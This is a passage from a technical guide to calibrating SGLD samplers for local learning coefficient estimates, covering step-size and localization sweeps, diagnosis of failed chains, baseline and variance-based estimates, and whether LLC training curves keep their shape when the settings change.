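| 0.00001 | 5.00 | 0.005 | 5.01 |
| 0.00005 | 5.02 | 0.02 | 5.04 |
| 0.0001 | 5.04 | 0.05 | 5.09 |
| 0.0003 | 5.11 | 0.15 | 5.26 |
| 0.005 | 8.00 | 2.19 | 10.19 |
| Perfect sampler | 5.00 | 11.54 | 16.54 |

Between 0.00001 and 0.0001, a tenfold increase in the step size changes the estimate by less than 2%. On a plot this is a perfect plateau, but its value is less than a third of what a perfect sampler would return. (The LLC itself is 55, half the number of directions.)

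The diagnostics would not reveal the error. At ε = 0.00005, the estimate drifts by less than 0.2% between the first tenth and the last half of the retained draws, and the chains agree. A chain ten times as long at ε = 0.0001 would give an estimate of about 5.5, which would hint at the error. The flat directions would need more than two million steps to reach 95% of their final variance.

With γ raised to 1, the same step sizes give a plateau from 4.99 to 5.06, almost the same as before, but a perfect sampler would now return 5.13. The plateau is therefore nearly right, while the similar-looking one at γ = 0.01 is badly wrong. At γ = 0.01, the flat directions contribute to the quantity being estimated, but the chain misses them. The stronger pull at γ = 1 removes their contribution from that quantity.

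The sweep therefore needs repeating at a second γ, at least for the chosen nβ and a few step sizes. If the estimate changes, γ is partly setting the scale of the measurement, and the reported result has to include it. If the estimate hardly changes, either few directions lie near the cutoff, or the chain is so short that its length, rather than γ, limits how far it moves from its starting point. A longer run at the weaker γ can distinguish these two cases, but in this example it would take millions of steps.

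*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* reports that the estimate for a single trained model varied log-linearly with γ at several step sizes, and attributes this to the volume of parameters growing as the pull weakens. The cutoff formula also predicts a steady change with log γ when curvatures are spread evenly over many scales. For such a model, the estimate has no plateau in γ, and a sweep over ε alone would not reveal the dependence on γ.

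It is safer to choose γ large enough for every direction to settle during burn-in. In a quadratic loss without negative curvature, the pull sets a minimum relaxation rate for every direction. All directions therefore reach 95% of their final variance by the end of burn-in if γ is at least 3 divided by the product of ε and the number of burn-in steps. For Carroll and colleagues' step size and burn-in, this gives γ = 24 instead of 0.01. The cutoff curvature is then 0.8, so the estimate leaves out many flat directions, but readers can see the setting that causes this. With γ = 0.01, checkpoints are still compared on a common scale because every chain has the same step size and length, but γ does not describe that scale.

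### The guidance of Lau and colleagues and of devinterp

Lau and colleagues tune the step size so that the average acceptance probability falls between 0.9 and 0.95. They compute this probability on about one step in twenty. Their advice for correcting a missed target is backwards, because they recommend a larger step when acceptance is too low, although by their own explanation low acceptance means the step is already too large. Acceptance also depends on the number of parameters, so the same target is much stricter for a large network than for a small one.

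This method needs no grid, so it takes less compute than searching for a plateau. However, it tests the error of single steps, not the estimate. Lau and colleagues therefore also look for a flat loss trace, and they discard the first 90% of each chain. Discarding those steps protects against counting the initial climb, but it leaves only a tenth of the compute for reducing random scatter.

The devinterp library supplies the sampler and some starting values. Timaeus, the research organisation behind the library, repeats the remark about art and science in its version 1 documentation, *devinterp.optim package*, and refers users to a calibration notebook. The documentation lists default values of 0.01 for the step size and 0 for the localization strength, and the library's sampling function sets nβ to m/log m for a batch of m examples. Users should always run a sweep before relying on these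 defaults. With m = 1,024, they give nβ ≈ 148, and plain SGLD would then diverge in any direction with a curvature above about 2.7. With γ = 0, only the limited length of the run keeps the chain near w*.

*DevInterp* version 2.0 (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) replaced much of the interface. A single function now returns the LLC estimate, the estimate for each chain and the loss traces, which is most of what a sweep needs. It expects language models by default, and code written for version 1 needs changes. The developers warn that all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters and link to a guide for choosing them.

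Their quick-start example uses ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, 4 chains and 200 draws, and passes no localization strength. If the step size follows the same convention as in version 1, these draws move a chain as far along a flat direction as 4,000 steps at Carroll and colleagues' setting, because the product of step size and chain length is the same. The larger step makes the chain unstable at curvatures above about 130, compared with 2,700 at Carroll and colleagues' setting. The example is a quick way to test an installation, but a study should pass every setting explicitly and record the library version.

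### Testing the pipeline on a known answer

Running the same code on a deep linear network with a known LLC tests whether it computes the right quantity, which a sweep on an ordinary network cannot do. The test can reveal that β was entered in place of nβ, or that the baseline loss was computed on the wrong data. Such a mistake usually produces an error that persists across step sizes. The test is less useful for finding mistakes in γ, because at the theoretical nβ the pull toward the trained weights hardly affects the estimate.

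*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used a deep linear network to choose the sampler settings, keeping those at which the LLC estimate matched the exact value. It then used these settings on the same architecture and data to measure how much each training example influences the model's predictions. The match also justified fixing two RMSProp-SGLD settings that made little difference, which shrank the grid. The settings plausibly transfer in this case because the network stayed the same, provided that the match holds over a range of step sizes.

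Whether this transfers to a transformer is much less certain. Furman and Lau state that accurate estimates for deep linear networks do not establish accuracy for nonlinear ones, and that a direct test will require new mathematics. Their main tests start at exact minima, on data with almost no noise. The estimates stayed accurate when they first trained the networks in the ordinary way, but a transformer checkpoint from the middle of training is further from a minimum than those networks were.

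Sampler settings do not transfer even among deep linear networks of different sizes. Lau and colleagues tuned each size class separately, and between 1,000 and 100 million parameters they lowered the step size from 0.0000005 to 0.00000002 and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. Testing on a model with a known answer can validate the code, but each new architecture needs its own sweep.

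Furman and Lau also describe a check that works for nonlinear networks. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. The LLC doesn't change either, so a good estimate should stay the same. Their estimates did so as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to set each layer's step size by hand, which is possible only when the rescaling is known. An estimator that passes this check may still give wrong estimates.

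### Freezing the settings before computing the curve

Once the sweep is complete, the sampler settings should stay fixed for the whole study. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier. They calibrated once for each set of experiments that varied one training setting, such as the learning rate, and used the resulting sampler settings at every checkpoint of every run.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tuned its sampler for numerical stability and used different settings across its five experiments. Three of them use γ = 1 and 2,000 steps, but the step size is 0.001 in two and 0.00001 in the third. A rough rule puts the effective localization at γ + 1/(εT), where ε is the step size and T is the number of steps. This gives about 1.5 for the first two experiments and 51 for the third, which alone could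 make the third experiment's estimates differ from the other two.

Frozen settings will suit some checkpoints better than others. But retuning only the checkpoints that look bad would be worse, because the change of settings could then cause a jump in the curve. If the frozen settings fail at an important checkpoint, the whole curve needs recomputing with new ones.

The greater danger is choosing settings because the curve looks right. Researchers often know when a model learned something and expect the LLC estimate to change at that point. A grid of 40 combinations produces 40 curves. If the curves were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing a spurious change at the expected time, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Curves from the same network are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but picking the most convincing curve still weakens the evidence it provides.

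Carroll and colleagues' rule limits this freedom because it depends on the plateau and not on the shape of the training curve. It still leaves room for judgement about where a plateau begins, and it does not cover γ. A rule written down before anyone computes the curve could be stricter:

1. A plateau is at least three neighbouring step sizes, each about three times the last, with estimates within 5% of each other and no diverged chains.
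2. A value of nβ qualifies only if some plateau step size is common to all calibration checkpoints. The study uses the largest nβ that qualifies, with the second-largest common step size.
3. The burn-in is long enough for the chosen γ to settle every direction, or the study describes its estimates as limited by chain length.
4. The plateau has to survive at the final chain length, and the study also reports estimates at a second γ.
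5. The study excludes chains only for reasons stated in advance, and reports how many it excluded.

The thresholds are only suggestions, and no study has established the best values. The fifth rule matters because researchers can influence the result by choosing which estimates to exclude, just as they can by choosing settings. Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverged ResNet18 estimates by hand, and report that these were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. Readers can check such a claim more easily when they know the exclusion criterion and how many estimates were removed.

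Calibrating on a training run with a different random seed, and leaving the run under study untouched until the settings are final, gives further protection but requires one more training run. If no combination passes, the acceptable options are longer chains, a stronger pull or a smaller nβ, each chosen using the calibration run.

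## Recognising failed runs: negative, exploding, drifting and unfinished estimates

A calibration sweep covers only a few checkpoints, so a full training curve will usually include some where the sampler fails. A failed run is obvious if it returns NaN, but more often it returns an ordinary-looking number, and the problem can be detected only from the loss trace, the gradient or a second run.

### Negative estimates and the slope at the checkpoint

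The LLC cannot be negative, because the low-loss region cannot grow when the loss tolerance shrinks. An estimate is negative when the average sampled loss is below the baseline. Unless the baseline is wrong, the chain has reached parameters with a lower loss than w*, so w* does not minimise the loss in the region the chain explores.

The usual cause is a slope. Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is exactly linear, L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g·x, where g is the gradient. The localized posterior is then proportional to

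exp( −nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖² )

Completing the square turns this into a bell curve with variance 1/γ in every direction, centred on x = −nβg/γ instead of on w*. The average loss is therefore nβ‖g‖²/γ below the baseline. Multiplying this difference by nβ gives Cai's formula for a constant slope, λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

Curvature limits how far downhill the chain can go. For one direction with slope g and curvature h, the variance is 1/a with a = nβh + γ, the centre is at −nβg/a, and the estimate becomes

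λ̂ = nβh/(2a) − ((nβ)²g²/a) · (1 − nβh/(2a))

The first term is the estimate a perfect sampler would return at a minimum, and the second is the effect of the slope. With g = 0.1, h = 1 and γ = 1, the estimate is about −4.5 at nβ = 1,000 but about +0.33 at nβ = 30. The minimum of this loss is 0.1 away from the checkpoint and 0.005 lower. That difference in loss lowers the estimate by 5 at nβ = 1,000 but by only 0.15 at nβ = 30.

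A positive estimate therefore doesn't prove that w* is a minimum. At nβ = 30, the slope reduces this direction's contribution by almost a third, to 0.33, but you couldn't tell that from the value alone. A network with 1,000 such directions would give an estimate of about 334 instead of 484.

Strengthening the pull is a less reliable remedy than the linear formula suggests. In the example at nβ = 1,000, raising γ from 1 to 100 leaves the estimate at −4.5 because the curvature already constrains the chain more than the pull does. At γ = 10,000 the estimate is −0.8, but the direction's correct contribution has fallen to 0.05, so the run measures very little. No value of γ makes this estimate positive. Lowering nβ below about 100 does, but it makes the measurement coarser.

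The beginning of the loss trace offers a quick test. With exact gradients and small steps, the first step changes the expected loss by about

(ε/2) · (sum of all curvatures − nβ‖g‖²)

A loss trace that falls from the start suggests that the starting point is on a slope. A rising trace is weaker evidence that it is not, because a large network has so many curved directions that their combined effect can outweigh a considerable slope. Computing the gradient on the full dataset settles whether there is a slope.

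### The slope effect in a real network

Cai measured how the estimate changes over training in a single-author preprint that covers one small architecture. Cai trained five networks, each with a different random initialisation, to classify MNIST's handwritten digits, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). At every checkpoint, Cai ran five chains of 100,000 steps per network at nβ = 10,000 and discarded the first 30% of each chain. Cai set the localization radius to the root-mean-square size of the network's weights, so γ changed between checkpoints.

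With the checkpoint's own loss as the baseline, the averages over the five networks were as follows:

| Epoch | Training loss | LLC estimate (standard deviation across networks) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | −15,513 (35) |
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 (315) |
| 8 | 0.249 | −3 (9) |
| 9 | 0.236 | 15 (10) |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 (9) |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 (6) |

Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average change in loss from the baseline. At epoch 0 the loss fell by about 1.55, from 2.30 to 0.75, which means the sampler had trained the network. The small scatter between networks at epoch 0 doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because all five runs failed in the same way.

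The estimate changes sign between epochs 8 and 9, but this need not reflect any special change in the network. Further training cut the loss from 0.236 to 0.016, so the epoch 9 checkpoint was far from a minimum despite its positive estimate. A study that kept only the positive estimates would separate the checkpoints at an arbitrary epoch, and a different nβ would probably change which epoch that was.

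The upward trend is also hard to interpret as growing complexity. Between epochs 1 and 100, the checkpoint's loss fell by about 0.78 and the average sampled loss by about 0.42. The difference, multiplied by 10,000, accounts for the whole rise of roughly 3,500 in the estimate. Much of that rise occurs because the sampler could still reduce the loss from the epoch 1 checkpoint, and by epoch 100 training had already made that reduction.

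Furman and Lau avoid the slope by changing the data. When they tracked deep linear networks through training, they replaced the training labels with the outputs of the checkpoint they were studying. Each checkpoint then has zero error on its own dataset, so it is a global minimum. The estimate rose each time the network learned a linear map of higher rank, as theory predicts. For classifiers, the checkpoint's output probabilities could be the targets, since cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions match the targets.

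With this remedy, however, the estimate describes how many ways the weights can change without changing what the network computes on these inputs, and it contains no information about the true labels. This may suit a researcher studying internal structure, but the result does not belong on the same curve as estimates from the training loss.

### Chains that fall to a different solution

A chain can also stay near w* for thousands of steps and then drop abruptly to a lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports this in an 18-parameter network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. In the network's known solutions, the inputs' weight vectors form regular polygons with four, five or six corners, and the more degenerate solutions tend to have a higher loss.

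Chen and colleagues first used the same sampler settings everywhere, because they couldn't predict which solution a training run would visit. The estimates for the highly degenerate solutions came out negative because some chains left the solution where they started and settled at another with a lower loss, as the loss traces show. Chen and colleagues note that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. This ranking supports the estimates less than it seems to, because a chain that starts at a higher loss has further to fall. In this model the high-loss solutions are also the degenerate ones, so falling chains would produce much the same ranking.

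For their final values, they ran 10 chains of 10,000 steps at each solution and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the starting point. They divided the solutions into groups of three with similar losses and chose a step size for each group by hand so that most of its chains passed. The step sizes ranged from 0.0000005 for the group with the highest loss to 0.00005 for the group with the lowest.

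Theory gives exact LLCs for the three solutions in the lowest-loss group:

| Solution | True LLC | Estimate (standard deviation across surviving chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Five corners | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Five corners, with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Six corners | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

All three estimates are 6% to 17% too high, which is reasonable for a hard case. The estimate of 9.9 is also above 9, the largest possible LLC for 18 parameters.

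Discarding chains that move to another solution makes sense when the goal is to estimate the LLC of the original one. Suppose that eight of ten chains stay near the original solution and give estimates of 7, while two move halfway through their runs to a solution whose loss is 0.02 lower and whose LLC is 8.5. With 5,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 587, so each of the two gives an estimate of about 1.9. The average over all ten is then 6.0, which looks plausible but is not the LLC of either solution.

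The filter still passes a chain that falls during its last 5% of draws, and in this example that chain's estimate would be about 0.5 too low. Chains that wander furthest from the starting point are the most likely to fall, so removing them may also remove legitimate high-loss draws and lower the estimate. If the loss at w* is slightly above the minimum of its own basin, healthy chains also dip below the baseline, and discarding them raises the estimate. The filter also removes most of the evidence that w* was not a minimum, because every remaining chain has at least 95% of its draws at or above the baseline.

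The different step sizes also make the estimates harder to compare. Every chain had 10,000 steps, so along a flat direction a chain could move about 0.07 at the smallest step size and 0.7 at the largest. The most degenerate solutions were run at the smallest step size, so their chains could move the least, which by itself tends to lower an estimate. This could explain some of the gap between their estimates, which start at 0, and those of the lowest-loss group, which range from 7.7 to 9.9. Rerunning the low-loss solutions at the smallest step size would show how much.

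Chen and colleagues blame a poorly chosen step size for the falls and report that a smaller one helps, though it requires more steps. A smaller step works if the chain crosses a barrier only because its steps are too coarse, but the posterior itself may favour the other solution. At nβ = 587, a loss 0.02 lower makes a point more than 100,000 times as probable. The pull they used towards the original solution, γ = 0.1, makes a point at distance 1 only 5% less probable. To offset that loss difference at distance 1, γ would have to be about 23. If the posterior does favour the other solution, an accurate sampler would eventually leave the original one, and a smaller step only delays this until after the run has ended.

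The simplest way to catch a chain whose loss falls below the baseline is to plot the baseline as a horizontal line on the loss trace. If the chains start on a slope, they usually all drop below the line early on. If they fall to another solution, they drop suddenly and at different times. When only a few chains fall, a study can discard them and report how many it discarded. When most fall, the localization is too weak for the question being studied.

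### Exploding estimates

Steps that are too large for the curvature inflate the estimate or make it NaN. Between these two outcomes, the loss trace has spikes where the chain enters a steep region and then leaves it.

An estimate above d/2, half the parameter count, almost always means that the steps are too large, although in a model with only 18 parameters random scatter can also push an estimate slightly over this limit. The limit is rarely useful in a large network unless the sampler varies only part of it, such as a single attention head. In that case, d counts only the weights that the sampler can change.

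The size of normal fluctuations gives a more sensitive check. For a quadratic loss at its minimum, nβ times the sampled excess loss has an average of λ̂ and a standard deviation of at most √λ̂. An estimate of 100 should come from a trace that fluctuates by no more than about 10 on this scale, apart from mini-batch noise. Isolated spikes of several hundred don't belong to that distribution. Comparing the mean of the losses with their median is a quick way to find them, since a few spikes raise the mean and barely affect the median. (For estimates near 1 or below, the two differ even in a healthy run.)

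When one chain returns NaN, the average of the chains that finished is also suspect, because every chain used the same step size. The others may have finished only by chance, and the contribution of steep directions to their estimates is probably already inflated. A run without any NaN is only weak evidence that the step size is small enough. If each chain has a 10% chance of diverging, a run of four chains will finish without a NaN about two-thirds of the time.

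Published accuracy figures have the same weakness. Furman and Lau report 93 to 100 completed experiments for each of their five smaller deep linear network sizes, but only 54 for the largest, which has about 100 million parameters. They attribute these numbers to their computing resources and to chains that blew up, but don't say how many experiments were lost to each. The accuracy reported for the largest size therefore covers only the runs that finished.

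The remedy is to use a smaller step size for all chains, with proportionally more steps so that they still explore as far. Halving ε and doubling the number of steps is also the best way to test whether the original step size was inflating the estimate. If the estimate falls clearly, it was. If the estimate rises, the step size was probably not the main problem, and the run may have been too short.

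### Unfinished estimates

If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, the estimate is usually too low. The chain should therefore run until the loss stops rising, though it is hard to tell when it has.

A trace can look flat on an ordinary plot long before the estimate has converged. For example, a network might have 100 directions for every factor of ten in curvature, over many factors of ten, and a pull too weak to matter. Each direction adds ½ to the estimate once the chain has explored it, and ten times as many steps let the chain explore directions that are ten times flatter, so the estimate grows by 50 with every tenfold increase in steps. Over the second half of a 4,000-step run, it rises by only 15. If the estimate is around 150, individual draws scatter by about 12, so a rise of 15 over 2,000 steps is easy to miss.

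Slow drift is easier to see when the loss is plotted against the logarithm of the step number, because it then appears as a straight line rising to the end of the run. A more exact check compares average losses over windows that double in length, such as steps 500 to 1,000, 1,000 to 2,000 and 2,000 to 4,000. If the increases between windows shrink quickly, a somewhat longer chain will level off. If they stay equal, no chain of practical length will, and the options are to strengthen γ or to report that chain length limits the estimate.

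If the loss slopes at the starting point, it may rise quickly while the chain spreads out in the steep directions, then fall slowly as the chain drifts downhill along the gentler ones. The estimate then depends on when the run stops, and may even change sign if the run continues. Burn-in doesn't help, because discarding the early rise means a larger share of the remaining samples come from the decline.

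### Errors in the baseline

An error in the baseline loss L(w*) can make an estimate useless even if the run samples the posterior perfectly, because the error is multiplied by nβ. If the losses of individual examples have standard deviation s, a baseline computed from m random examples has an error of about s/√m. Keeping its effect on the estimate below 1 requires roughly (nβs)² examples. With s = 2, that is 3,600 examples at nβ = 30 and 20 billion at nβ = 72,000, so at the higher value the baseline must be computed on the full dataset.

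Using the lowest loss seen during the run as the baseline prevents negative estimates, but it can make the estimate far too high when the recorded losses are noisy. Cai tested this on the loss u² at nβ = 10,000. Each recorded loss was the average of 64 noisy evaluations, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 0.00025. The estimate was 11.0, although the correct value for that step size is 0.53. For the degenerate loss u²v² it was also 11.0, where a perfect sampler would return 0.43.

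The error comes from taking the minimum of 70,000 noisy losses. The noise in the lowest one is typically more than four standard deviations below zero. Here that is an error of about 0.001 in the loss, which becomes about 11 when multiplied by nβ. Recording more draws makes the error larger, because the minimum of a larger sample tends to be lower.

In the digit classifiers, the same rule of using the lowest loss along the path as the baseline failed in the other direction, making the estimate too low. A chain in a high-dimensional space almost never returns to the bottom of the basin, so the baseline was too high. At epoch 100 it was about 0.045, while the checkpoint's loss was 0.016, and the estimate was 91 instead of 373.

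Baseline errors are easy to diagnose because testing for them requires no new sampling. Recomputing L(w*) on different examples shifts every chain's estimate by the same amount. If the shift is too large and a pass over the full dataset would take too long, the program can evaluate w* on the same mini-batches as the chain and average the differences. Much of the noise then cancels, since an unusually hard batch raises both losses. This adds a forward pass per recorded step, but chains that use the same sequence of batches can share these passes.

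### Estimates from the variance of the loss

The variance-based estimate, λ̂ᵥ = (nβ)² Var[L(w)], avoids baseline errors because adding a constant to the loss leaves its variance unchanged. Near a minimum, the excess loss approximately follows a gamma distribution with variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² recovers the learning coefficient λ. Cai credits the method to Toru Imai, who proposed it in 2019. Imai proved that the estimate converges to λ under the assumptions of singular learning theory when β is proportional to 1/log n.

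Imai's variance-based estimate uses the loss on the full dataset. With mini-batches, the noise in each recorded loss adds to the variance, which is then multiplied by (nβ)². This biases the estimate upward, whereas in the ordinary estimate the noise largely averages out over the draws. For u² in the toy test, the noise alone should add 6.25 to the variance-based estimate, which was 6.83 without correction.

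Cai's correction evaluates the loss several times at each retained position, using a new mini-batch each time. Differences between evaluations at the same position can only be noise, so the program uses their variance to measure the noise and subtracts the noise's contribution. This lowered the toy estimates to 0.58 for u² and 0.43 for u²v², close to the expected 0.55 and 0.42. Cai proves that the corrected value is unbiased for the path the chain took, provided that the evaluation batches are not used to move the chain. Standard LLC code would need changing, because it records the loss on the same batch it uses to compute the step.

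The correction also needs enough evaluations per position. On u²v², with negative results set to zero, two evaluations gave an average estimate of 1.83 with a standard deviation of 1.20 across five runs. Eight gave the right average but a standard deviation of 0.37, and sixteen reduced that to 0.10. For the digit classifiers, Cai used 512 evaluations of 64 examples each, or 32,768 examples per position. A pass over all 60,000 training images would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no noise to correct. The method makes more sense for datasets too large to evaluate in full at each position.

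With or without the correction, the variance responds to a slope. For an exactly linear loss,

λ̂ᵥ = +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

This is the ordinary estimate with its sign reversed. Someone who switches to the variance because the ordinary estimate is −3,000 may get +3,000, which looks like the result of a complex network instead of a failed run.

Slope affects the variance-based estimate much less in curved directions. Cai's formula for a quadratic loss implies that curvature multiplies the slope effect by (γ/a)³. In the example with g = 0.1, h = 1 and γ = 1, the variance-based estimate at nβ = 1,000 is 0.499, while the ordinary estimate is −4.5. The slope shifts the centre of the distribution but hardly changes the spread of the losses once the chain can reach the minimum. The remaining slope effect comes mainly from directions whose curvature is below the cutoff γ/(nβ).

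For the digit classifiers, the same chains gave these results under five ways of turning sampled losses into an estimate:

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, checkpoint as baseline | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss, lowest loss on the path as baseline | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean loss, lowest loss on the path at epoch 100 as baseline | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
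| Variance, corrected for noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The values rise in one row, fall in three, and fall and then rise in the last. The late rise appears only after the noise correction, because the correction removes 77.5% of the variance at epoch 40 but only 59% at epoch 100. At this localization scale, the late rise appeared in all five networks. It remained in only two of them when Cai subtracted the part of each loss that the gradient at the checkpoint predicts, so the gradient may be responsible for the rise. Cai presents the result as a feature of a measurement at one scale and does not claim that the LLC itself fell and rose.

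The ordinary and variance-based estimates differ even at a true minimum. In a quadratic loss, a direction at the cutoff curvature adds ¼ to the ordinary estimate and ⅛ to the variance-based one, so mixing them in a single training curve would create false jumps. They are more useful as checks on each other. If the variance-based estimate is far above the ordinary one, the likely causes are uncorrected noise, a slope or spikes in the trace, and each is a reason to examine the run more closely.

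### Symptoms, causes and remedies

A single run can fail in several of these ways, and fixing one may make another worse. A smaller step size stops explosions but leaves more runs unfinished. A stronger pull toward the starting point keeps the sampler from moving to other solutions, but it also changes the quantity being estimated.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
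| Negative estimate; all traces fall from the start | Slope at w* | Compute the gradient on the full dataset | Lower nβ (coarser measurement), or use the network's own outputs as labels (a different question) |
| Positive estimate while training is still reducing the loss | Slope hidden by curved directions | Repeat at a higher nβ and see whether the estimate falls | The same as for a negative estimate |
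| Some traces drop suddenly below the baseline | Chain has moved to another solution | Draw the baseline on the trace and compare chains | Stronger γ (fewer flat directions count), or discard the chains and report how many |
| NaN, spikes, or an estimate above d/2 | Step size too large | Halve ε and double the number of steps | Smaller ε for every chain (more computation) |
| Trace still rising on a logarithmic step axis | Chain too short | Compare average losses over windows that double in length | Longer chains (more computation), or stronger γ |
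| All chains shift together when the baseline is recomputed | Noise in L(w*) | Recompute L(w*) on other examples | Full dataset or shared mini-batches (extra forward passes) |
| Variance-based estimate far above the ordinary one | Mini-batch noise, slope or spikes | Evaluate the loss repeatedly at one position | Subtract the noise (many evaluations); a slope remains |

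## Whether a training curve keeps its shape when the settings change

Most researchers who track the LLC over training accept that the absolute value of an estimate depends on the settings, but they usually argue that the shape of the curve does not. If the estimate rises, peaks at step 40,000 and then falls, the same pattern should appear at any reasonable settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland appeal to this idea when they say that many applications need relative changes more than absolute values. The argument holds for some kinds of error but not for others, and the published tests cover only part of it.

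### Order, direction and timing

Claims about a training curve's shape can concern order, direction or timing, and each kind needs different evidence. An order claim is that the estimate is higher at one checkpoint than at another. A direction claim is that the estimate rises or falls throughout a period, which requires every neighbouring pair of checkpoints to be in the right order. A timing claim is that a peak, trough or plateau occurs at a particular step.

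All three survive if the settings distort every checkpoint in the same way. If every estimate is 30% too low, or 20 too high, a higher LLC still gives a higher estimate, so peaks and troughs stay where they are. The same is true whenever the estimate is an increasing function of the LLC and that function is the same at every checkpoint. But finite steps inflate an estimate more where the loss curves more sharply, and a leftover gradient lowers it more when the gradient is larger. Curvature and gradient both change during training, so these errors can change the curve's shape.

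The timing of a peak is the most fragile of the three because a curve is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose the true curve peaks at 200 and is 2 lower ten checkpoints to either side. If new settings tilt the curve by 0.2 per checkpoint, the peak moves by five checkpoints, although the tilt adds only 4 (2%) across those 20 checkpoints.

### Order among networks with a known LLC

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether LLC estimates rank networks correctly in their benchmark of deep linear networks. Their order preservation rate is the share of all network pairs that the estimates put in the same order as the true LLCs. A size class of 100 networks has 4,950 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. With RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, the ranking became reliable at smaller step sizes than the estimates themselves did, so chains that have not explored enough to give the right LLCs can still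 be used to rank networks.

This is the best direct evidence for the defence, but it compares different networks, and checkpoints of one network are harder to rank. Each size class mixes networks of very different depths and widths, so many pairs have very different LLCs. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations s and e, the expected rate is

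1 − arctan(e/s)/π

If errors are about 5% (e = 0.05) and true values typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2 (s = 0.8), the rate is 98%. If the errors are the same but true values typically differ from the average by only 5%, the rate is 75%.

Miki Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks shows how close the LLCs of two checkpoints can be. In a network with two layers of 10 × 10 weights, the LLC is 47 when the network has learned a linear map of rank 5 and 48 when it has learned one of rank 6. With independent errors of 5%, the two estimates would be in the right order only 62% of the time. Errors at two checkpoints of the same network are usually correlated, which makes the order more reliable, but the benchmark does not measure by how much.

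Estimates at small step sizes may also rank networks well simply because they track network size. When steps are tiny, the sampled loss rises in proportion to a sum of the curvatures, weighted by each parameter's step size. Larger networks tend to have both larger sums and larger LLCs, so almost any measure of size would rank them fairly well. Hitchcock and Hoogland don't compare their rates with the rate a plain parameter count would achieve. A benchmark of one architecture at increasing ranks would remove the advantage of tracking size and come closer to what happens during training.

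### Order can reverse even with a perfect sampler

The settings can also change the order without any sampling error. Take two networks with quadratic losses. Network A has ten directions of curvature 1, and network B has four of curvature 100. Their LLCs are 5 and 2. The estimates depend on the cutoff curvature γ/(nβ), below which a direction hardly counts:

| Cutoff curvature | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
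|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| 1.54 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.82 |

All the directions count at a low cutoff, and A has more of them, but only B's steep directions contribute much at a high cutoff. If training turned A into B, the curve would fall from 4.95 to 2.00 at a cutoff of 0.01 and rise from 0.45 to 1.82 at a cutoff of 10. Both curves would be correct for their settings.

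The timing of a rise can shift in the same way. Suppose a network has ten directions whose curvature grows tenfold every 1,000 training steps, from 0.001 at the start to 1,000 at step 6,000. Its LLC is 5 throughout, but the estimate climbs from near 0 to 5 and is halfway there when the curvature equals the cutoff. That happens at step 1,000 for a cutoff of 0.01 and at step 4,000 for a cutoff of 10. The choice of γ would therefore affect where in training a researcher looks for an event that matches the rise.

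A training curve keeps its shape under a new cutoff in a few cases. If every curved direction is far steeper than both the old and new cutoffs, the estimates barely change. If every direction is far flatter than both, each estimate is close to the sum of the curvatures divided by twice the cutoff. Quadrupling the cutoff then divides the whole curve by four without changing its shape, though the curve tracks total curvature and gives little information about degeneracy. The shape also stays the same if training changes the number of curved directions but not the mix of curvatures. It can change when the number of directions and their steepness change differently, as between A and B.

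### The checks behind the published stages

The stage divisions that made LLC curves popular come from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose study of a language model and a regression transformer was later titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They smooth the curve with a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical fit) and compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A stage ends where this slope is zero, or where it is closest to zero and below a small tolerance. They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the slope is taken against the step or its logarithm. Switching between the step and its logarithm can move a boundary at a plateau where the curve only slows down, but not one at a true peak or trough, where the slope is zero on both scales.

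Their appendices describe several checks on the regression model:

| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset the sampler draws from | 1,024 to 524,288 examples | Estimates soon stop changing as the dataset grows |
| Mini-batch size | 1,024 to 8,192 | Negligible difference, whether the loss comes from the same batch as the gradient or a new one |
| Random seed | The same at every checkpoint, or different | Same overall shape, but noisier with different seeds |
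| Form of the loss | Two ways of treating prompts of different lengths | Same order across eight checkpoints, with similar values except at the last |
| Step size, inverse temperature and localization | A grid at training step 27,072 | Used to choose the settings |

None of the first four changes alters nβ or γ. The grid does, but only at one checkpoint, and the other checkpoints served only to confirm that the chosen settings were stable. The appendices on estimation and on stage boundaries do not give the boundaries for any other step size, inverse temperature or localization strength. The checks therefore support the order of the estimates at one setting of the posterior, but do not show whether the stages would move at another.

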